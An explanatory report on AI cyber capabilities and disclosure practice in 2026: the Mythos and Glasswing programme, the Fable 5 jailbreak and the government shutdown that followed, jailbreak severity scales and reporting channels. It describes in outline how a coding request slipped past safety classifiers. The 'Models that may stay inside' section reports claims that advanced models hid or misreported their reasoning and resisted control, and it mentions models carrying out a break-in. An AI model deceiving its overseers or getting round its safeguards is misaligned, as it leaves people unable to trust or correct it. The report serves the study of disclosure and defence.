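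The second failure was more serious. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. One was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed the model's location partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI. The group reportedly still had access more than two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

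The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Nothing in these reports suggests that it copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out, which Meta couldn't do after LLaMA leaked. But the public knows about this group only because someone described it to a journalist, so there may have been others.

### How long was the head start?

Anthropic widened access in steps.

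| 2026 | Who could use what |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced access for about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public could use Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards |
| 21 August | Business customers on Claude's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to models including Mythos 5.1 |

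The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). But Fable 5's safety classifiers block hacking work, so only people who found a jailbreak could get the ability that Anthropic had been withholding. Someone found one within days, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for almost three weeks.

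A week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level hacking abilities. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Fable 5's safeguards avoided much of that problem by blocking useful security work along with the dangerous kind, which makes the release easier to reconcile with the earlier statement.

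In August Anthropic took a middle course. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos works in the background. The customer receives only a result, such as a suggested patch, and can't ask Mythos to write an attack. This lets far more defenders benefit than vetting people one by one would, but they depend on Anthropic and its partners to decide what counts as a defensive task.

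Rivals quickly matched some of Claude Mythos's abilities. In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving fast. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. But in May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of Mythos outperformed GPT-5.5 and completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

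The gap was wider in building attacks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview reached the most severe level of attack on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Anthropic supported the benchmark's development, but the difference is large.

Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can recall them after release. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early October and early November. This is an extrapolation, and the lag may be different for the rarer skill of building complete attacks. These dates are a little earlier than Anthropic expected in June, when it predicted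 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

Anthropic's partners may stay ahead for longer than this, because they keep getting newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists successors to Mythos Preview, with access to at least the first two limited to vetted organisations. But a newer model doesn't protect anyone from flaws that an attacker can find with an older one.

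### Could weaker models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding software flaws, argued that much of this ability was never scarce. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small or cheap models the code behind two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models found the simpler flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of words). The other flaw, which was 27 years old, was much harder; one model worked it out fully and another partly.

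Fort acknowledged that he had first cut out the relevant piece of code and explained what it did. That removed most of the search through an operating system's millions of lines of code. For the harder flaw, his question also hinted at the kind of mistake to look for.

Many of the models also flagged the code as unsafe after the flaw was fixed. Fort later showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one correctly labeled it safe every time, and three labeled it unsafe every time. A tool with this error rate would send maintainers many false alarms unless something else checked its answers.

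Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, ran a test closer to the conditions in which Mythos had worked. It told several models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which files to search but not what to look for. None found either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right part of the file.

AISLE then answered the main objection in *System Over Model*, which describes a simple program that has a small model work through an entire codebase with no hint about where to look. The program, which AISLE released for anyone to use, repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort added that AISLE's main system had found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic finished scanning it. FreeBSD's security team confirmed them.

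Semgrep's and AISLE's results are consistent with each other if the program around the model matters as much as the model. Anyone who could build such a program, or download AISLE's, could find some of the simpler flaws without Mythos, so restricting it did little to keep those flaws from attackers. But Fort's small models only described how an attack might work. He didn't ask them to build and run one, and none came up with the most inventive step in Mythos's attack on FreeBSD. The case for restricting Mythos therefore rests mainly on its ability to build attacks, which AISLE's tests barely measured.

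### Flaws found and flaws fixed

At least at first, the partners used the time to find and fix flaws. In its first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Other companies used a weaker public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work this quickly because they were fixing their own code.

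Open-source maintainers couldn't. Anthropic had told them about 530 serious flaws by then, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches to arrive as its 90-day waiting period ran out, but by November the proportion was no better. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for flaws of every severity as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
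|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported. The share of real flaws they patched is hard to judge, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and these may include false alarms.

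VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave an even lower and more widely quoted figure of 217 fixes, taken from the ledger. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) gave the rest of the breakdown, including 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. He described all of these as validated, although some of the reports were unchecked. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard for the same day counts 629 patches. He also noted that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that neither total includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft quietly make in their own products.

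The trend also depends on whose count is used. Between early September and November, maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws by VulnCheck's count, but 208 more by Anthropic's. VulnCheck's September analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), quoted the dashboard total of 421 patches used as the baseline for Anthropic's figure. Even at the faster rate, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch everything already reported.

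Delay gives other people time to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, though this count covers only flaws whose details Anthropic had revealed. In November VulnCheck also cited about 1,670 ledger entries marked as duplicates as a sign that others were finding flaws first. It seems to have misread the label, which Anthropic uses when two of its own entries describe the same flaw.

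Human review limits how quickly possible flaws can be confirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws as of October. The new service lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which shifts much of the checking to them. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had published his verdict on 25 of Anthropic's reports. He judged that 19 weren't security flaws and the other six were minor.

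AI could in principle write the patches too, but it isn't yet reliable at this. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely succeeded. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. The sample is small and demanding, but defenders most need help with flaws of this kind.

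Glasswing's head start thus helped organisations with their own security staff the most. In open-source software, flaws were found faster than people could fix them, so Anthropic had to keep a large number of unfixed flaws secret. Paying for more of maintainers' time might have protected the public better than further scanning. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups at the launch and another $35 million in August, but the August donation was in credits for using Claude.

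### The attacks that came anyway

In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

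The rise began about five months after the Glasswing announcement, so defenders had a few months to prepare. It doesn't show that criminals had acquired Mythos's rarer skills, which they evidently didn't need. It also doesn't show that Glasswing failed, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. VulnCheck had found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws it credited to Anthropic. That is encouraging, but the unpatched flaws matter most.

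### When publishing costs little

By contrast, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes the work. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make a key 2⁶⁴ times easier to break.

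HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it, so attackers had nothing to break into and the only fix needed was not to adopt it. Keeping the weakness secret would have been more dangerous than disclosing it, since the government might have made HAWK a standard while others found the same weakness. The same attack on a signature method that banks already used would have been a much harder case, because replacing it could take years.

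### Models that may stay inside

By November some staff at AI companies doubted that a head start for defenders would be enough for the next models. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous and the models are secret, so outsiders can't check how widely staff share this view or how well founded it is.

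These employees worried about the models' own behaviour as well as what customers might do with them. They said the models had become hard to control even in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Vetting customers, as Glasswing does, wouldn't solve these problems. Some people favoured reserving the strongest models for the companies' own use, which would also give those companies a growing advantage over everyone else.

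OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports that claim, because the models that carried it out had not yet been released.

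## What happened when a private jailbreak report reached the US government?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US government restricted the model so severely that Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the model's safeguards and reported it privately. The model was offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic later found that weaker models could do everything it had tested from the report, but few people could check this because the report stayed private.

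### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only vetted partners could use. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found the bypass and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that every leading company's models worried him. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

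Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
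| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. and switches off both models by about 10 p.m. |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked all users from both models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't written the underlying powers with publicly accessible AI systems in mind.

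### What did Amazon's researchers show?

The fullest public account of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first reward scheme for reporting software flaws. Anthropic had asked her to review it. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

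The researchers gave Fable 5 code that contained flaws, some already public and others planted for the test. The model refused a direct request about security but answered an ordinary-looking coding request. Moussouris called this normal defensive work and argued that Anthropic couldn't block it without making the model worse at repairing software. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’*.

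In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave this task to eight other models: five of its own, two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

This is strong evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because the test used already-known flaws. Fable 5 runs on a model that can find flaws other models miss, so officials could reasonably ask whether a similar request would make it find them. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such ability. It also said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extremely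 strong. Neither organization seems to have published a test of the original bypass on harder code.

Anthropic's first account was also less complete than its later one. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, described the technique as finding a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic did not mention the exploit demonstration until 30 June. The omission doesn't undermine the eight-model comparison, but it is a reason to have someone other than the developer summarise such a report.

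### The government's case

Officials had reason to be alarmed, because Anthropic had spent two months warning that Mythos-level hacking ability was too dangerous for general release, and a major technology company was now telling them that the safeguards on such a model had failed. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a bypass of Fable 5 was more worrying than the same bypass of a weaker model, even if the first examples looked identical.

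The government's main complaint was that Anthropic didn't act at once. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, gives a similar account of what led to the order.

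Anthropic could hardly have fixed the jailbreak within the 90-minute deadline, since its eventual solution involved training a new safety classifier. Its realistic choice was whether to pause the model. A voluntary pause of a few days, while CAISI repeated Amazon's test, would probably have harmed Anthropic less than the order did. But Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release anything new. That seems right as a general rule, though it's a weaker argument against briefly pausing a model that Anthropic itself had described as exceptionally dangerous without safeguards.

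The bypass was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan described an earlier fight over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models, and distrust over the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Fortune (2026) also listed fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use.

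### What did the secrecy protect?

Private circulation seems to have kept the technique from attackers while Fable 5 was unpatched. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the technique. Anthropic first described it in general terms on the day it switched the model off, and Moussouris gave a fuller description within days. The model came back with a classifier trained to block the technique, so attackers who learned of it from these accounts never had a chance to use it on the unpatched version.

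That is roughly what coordinated disclosure is meant to achieve, though here it happened by accident. But the benefit was small if the eight other models are a fair guide to what attackers could already do.

The same secrecy kept outside experts from checking the evidence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so they could argue only from their general knowledge of AI models. They also overstated their case by writing that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, since Mythos Preview had been well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks.

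Anthropic had a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" and that the official letter contained no specifics. Two weeks later, CNAS still described the severity of the bypass as contested. CNAS also wrote that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken Fable 5, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. What those companies found is not on the public record, so the evidence against Fable 5 may have been stronger than the Amazon report alone, or the callers may have been repeating Amazon's warning.

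More people could have checked the report without making it public. METR had already shown that an outsider could read Anthropic's confidential material and publish an assessment of it. Moussouris's review was a step toward this kind of outside scrutiny, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she had spent years renegotiating export controls that threatened defensive security work. She was an expert, but the administration was unlikely to see her as neutral. Kahn recounts an Axios report in which an official said that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her might have made matters worse.

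CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for such cases. They would repeat the reported attack and variations on it, test other companies' models, assess the danger and decide what to make public. With this process in place, someone would have compared Fable 5 with other models before the order instead of afterwards. Testing variations would also show whether the bypass worked on anything harder. But a government in a dispute with a company may not judge that company's model independently, particularly if one of the agencies involved was already lobbying for controls.

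### The price of the fix

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many more, so outsiders can't weigh the extra blocked requests against the added protection.

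Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, which was one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration. The fix may therefore have provided almost no protection for the flaws described in Amazon's report, because Opus 4.8 could do the same job. The fix is useful only if the technique could also have drawn out skills that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks, and nobody has publicly answered whether it could.

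Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it had already made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique got responses to requests within this margin but not to the dangerous requests beyond it. Treating this as an emergency meant tightening the part of the system that most affects legitimate users.

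Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that defenders spend all day on routine coding and debugging, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Bianco (2026) raised a broader complaint in *The safety penalty*, warning that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams while they are responding to attacks. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that security professionals gained wider access in October, but this helps only those who apply and pass the vetting.

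The government had also acted against one of the better-protected models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was one of two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's July tests, while the safeguards of the other two were each broken for under $300. FAR.AI published these results after Fable 5's return, so they don't show how well the original safeguards would have held up.

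### A scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compared this to computer security before software flaws had standard severity scores. If nobody can eliminate a class of problem, people need a common way to decide which cases to handle first.

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, wrote that the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The last column of the table gives an unofficial, illustrative assessment of the Amazon bypass on these axes, based on public information.

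| Axis | What it measures | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, on Anthropic's evidence |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | More than one flaw, but the full range is unclear |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Limited, since Moussouris described several manual steps |
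| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Either the maximum or zero |

The four scores add up to a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

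Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model found it today, attackers would have no capability gain, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

Under this rule, the Amazon bypass would probably score CJS-0. That is convenient for Anthropic, which argued in June mainly that other models could do the same, then made that comparison the first test on its scale. The test is still sensible, because a government that wants to reduce attacks should care about what attackers gain from a bypass.

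The rule can underrate a jailbreak when the person reporting it is careful. Testing on known or planted flaws is the responsible choice because it creates no new danger. But other tools can usually find known flaws, so the test will tend to show no capability gain, even if the same jailbreak could uncover flaws nobody knew about. An assessor would need to try the technique on harder material before scoring it zero.

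### Does the scale reward secrecy?

On the draft's discoverability axis, a technique gets the full score if it is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. As written, the draft gives the Amazon bypass both the highest and the lowest possible score, because it was an ordinary-looking request that any programmer might make, but only a few people knew about it until the shutdown.

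If the score decides how urgently a company responds, it makes sense to take confidentiality into account, because a technique that one trustworthy person knows is less urgent than one on a public message board. But confidentiality describes only who has the technique now. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one rediscovery every three months on average, somebody else will probably have it within 90 days, so a score of zero is reasonable on the first day but increasingly wrong after that.

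The rule could also encourage the wrong behaviour, because a jailbreak gets a lower score, and perhaps a lower place in the queue, if a researcher reports it privately than if they post it online. Someone who, like Barton-Cooper, had received only an automated reply from xAI might conclude that they had to publish to get attention. The company keeps the low score for as long as the researcher stays silent, which gives it the same reason to delay that software vendors had before full disclosure.

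It's also unclear who counts as a trusted reporter. Pliny announced in July that he was delaying publication of a jailbreak, but he has published many others without waiting.

The scale limits these problems, because a zero on discoverability doesn't cancel the points from the other axes, and an assessor may raise the total. But the assessor doesn't have to raise it, and will often work for the company whose safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but point out that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation.

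CNAS's proposed scale has a similar axis, called diffusion, which also counts a technique as less dangerous when only one team has it. Under that proposal, though, a government body would score the jailbreaks. CNAS also measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task that an AI agent carries out alone, which Anthropic's four axes don't cover.

A simple fix would be to score how hard a technique is for a stranger to find, and to record separately who has it and when they got it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws, similarly has a base score for the flaw itself and a separate measure of whether working attack code is in circulation.

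### What happened to the scale afterwards

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). All three resemble axes in Anthropic's draft. No developer seems to have published a score for a newly reported jailbreak under either system, so it is too early to know whether different assessors would agree.

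By then, any score that depended on comparison with other models had changed. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the Chinese model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A jailbreak that made Fable 5 build such attacks might have been rated severe in June, but by October its capability gain would have been much lower, at least for attacks that GLM-5.3 could also build.

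That is a fair measure of what one more jailbreak adds. But if every developer relaxes its safeguards whenever a rival's model is easier to misuse, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

The episode also changed how people can report jailbreaks to Anthropic. Its new channel for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking doesn't pay researchers, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic still requires secrecy in its programme for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the new safeguards, so officials should hear about future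 problems from the company and not only from an investor.

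## Which disclosure practices have worked?

Telling someone who can fix the problem, and giving them time to do it, is the oldest practice and has the best evidence behind it. Rules that make authors write about the risks of their work are much more widespread, but they seem to affect what authors write more than how they act. Bounties and government channels are hard to judge because the organisations that run them publish few results.

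### Six recommendations from 2021

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, tried early on to write common rules for AI researchers. The table lists the six recommendations in its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) and how far people appear to have adopted them.

| Recommendation | Meant for | Adoption by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report a paper's contribution, likely consequences and computing use | Researchers | Partial, mostly through conference rules |
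| Discuss consequences with colleagues as a matter of routine | Researchers | Unknown |
| Review risks early in a project | Research leaders | Some companies already did, but published few details |
| Praise people who point out risks | Research leaders | Unknown |
| Judge how seriously authors discuss consequences | Conferences and journals | Common at large conferences |
| Review risky papers separately | Conferences and journals | Partial, since several conferences can reject papers on ethical grounds |

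The Partnership doesn't deserve all the credit, because NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had already required authors in 2020 to describe the broader impact of their work, and had announced a checklist about six weeks before the Partnership published its recommendations.

Authors were still filling in that checklist in 2026. One question is whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse. The guidance suggests usage rules, restricted access or filters, but requires only "a best faith effort". *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a legal paper on privacy, answers that the question doesn't apply because the paper releases no data or models. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) answers "No" to whether the work fully follows the conference's code of ethics, because the authors' materials didn't establish whether an ethics board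 had approved or exempted their study of human participants. A checklist can evidently reveal a gap, but someone still has to act on it.

According to *Recognition Without Mitigation*, six major security conferences reserved the right in 2026 to reject papers that break their ethics rules. The strictest, USENIX Security, requires authors to list either what they have done to reduce harm or the risks they have left in place.

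The Partnership recommended reporting computing use partly because the figure shows what someone else would need to build a similar model. As GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed, the cost of doing so largely determines how long a model stays scarce when its weights are withheld. But publishing the figure also helps imitators work out how much money to raise.

### Review boards and sealed papers

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes that AI companies review important work internally before publishing it. Researchers would first fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks. A board with at least one member each from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams would then recommend publishing, withholding or redacting the work. Wasil and colleagues expected a board to examine only three to ten major decisions in full at the rate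 companies were publishing at the time.

The proposal let each company decide whether its board's advice would be binding, and acknowledged that members might fear retaliation for opposing a paper their bosses were excited about. DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers, and ARC Evals later had its own advisory committee. No large developer seems to have announced a board that follows the proposal closely.

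Their other idea was a sealed archive, where researchers would store a time-stamped, encrypted write-up of a dangerous finding with a note explaining why they had withheld it. They would publish it when another team published much the same thing, or they could publish it after a set period. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which proved that he had found it first without revealing it.

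The archive would weaken one motive for rushing to publish, the fear that a rival will get the credit. Wasil and colleagues conceded that the two teams would probably still have to share the credit. They also suggested a way to appeal, since someone would have to decide when two papers were similar enough, and useful safety findings might come out more slowly. The sealed paper may also contain dangerous details that the rival's paper left out, in which case the rival's publication wouldn't justify releasing everything.

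Researchers could also use an archive like this to measure the rate at which other people rediscover withheld AI findings, which nobody has measured. Every entry would have a start date, and many would eventually have an end date, when someone else rediscovered the finding. Nobody seems to have built such an archive. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws uses the same kind of time-stamping, but Anthropic reveals a flaw when its waiting period ends, whether or not anyone has rediscovered it.

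### Finding someone to tell

A researcher who wants to warn a company first has to find out where to send the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found no reporting channel at 36% of them. Only 8% of the companies that build the underlying models lacked one.

A company with a disclosure channel may not want reports of jailbreaks. Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of report.

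| Kind of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies were much more willing to accept reports about threats to their customers' data or their own property than about what a model might help a criminal do. Google's policy excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. The first reason is reasonable for an ordinary software flaw, but it makes little sense for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a weapon, because the people at risk aren't using the model.

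Policies that mentioned AI were also better in other ways. About two-thirds of them offered researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the rest, and 65% specified how quickly the company would respond, compared with 31%. But Piao and colleagues didn't measure whether companies kept these promises.

*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) describes a weakness in image generators that the researchers reported to OpenAI and Google on 24 August. Following the companies' public guidance, they used OpenAI's form for reporting content and a feedback button in a Google product. Twenty-two days later, neither company had given a substantive reply. These channels also receive ordinary complaints, and a report of a new kind of attack could easily get lost among them.

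### One form for everyone

Shayne Longpre's group proposed a standard flaw report in 2025 and built a working version the next year. Before building it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media.

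The reporting form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Researchers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. They can then send one report to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. That would have saved Rich Barton-Cooper from reporting his jailbreak to one company after another. The system doesn't store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves.

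Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before, and their comments led to changes in its wording and fields. That shows people can use the form. Longpre and colleagues left it to later research to find out whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

They also still want stronger safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test systems in good faith. Some companies offer this for security research, but it may not clearly cover jailbreaking. On the HackerOne page for Anthropic's former disclosure programme, for example, standard safe harbour is marked yes, but the entry for AI safe harbour is blank. It may be blank only because nobody filled it in, but a cautious researcher would want to check.

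Researchers have to notify each affected developer themselves because developers rarely seem to pass reports on to one another. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they do, even when competitors' models might have the same flaw. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats privately, so some sharing may happen that outsiders can't see. The Forum doesn't seem to have published how many reports its members exchange or what they do with them.

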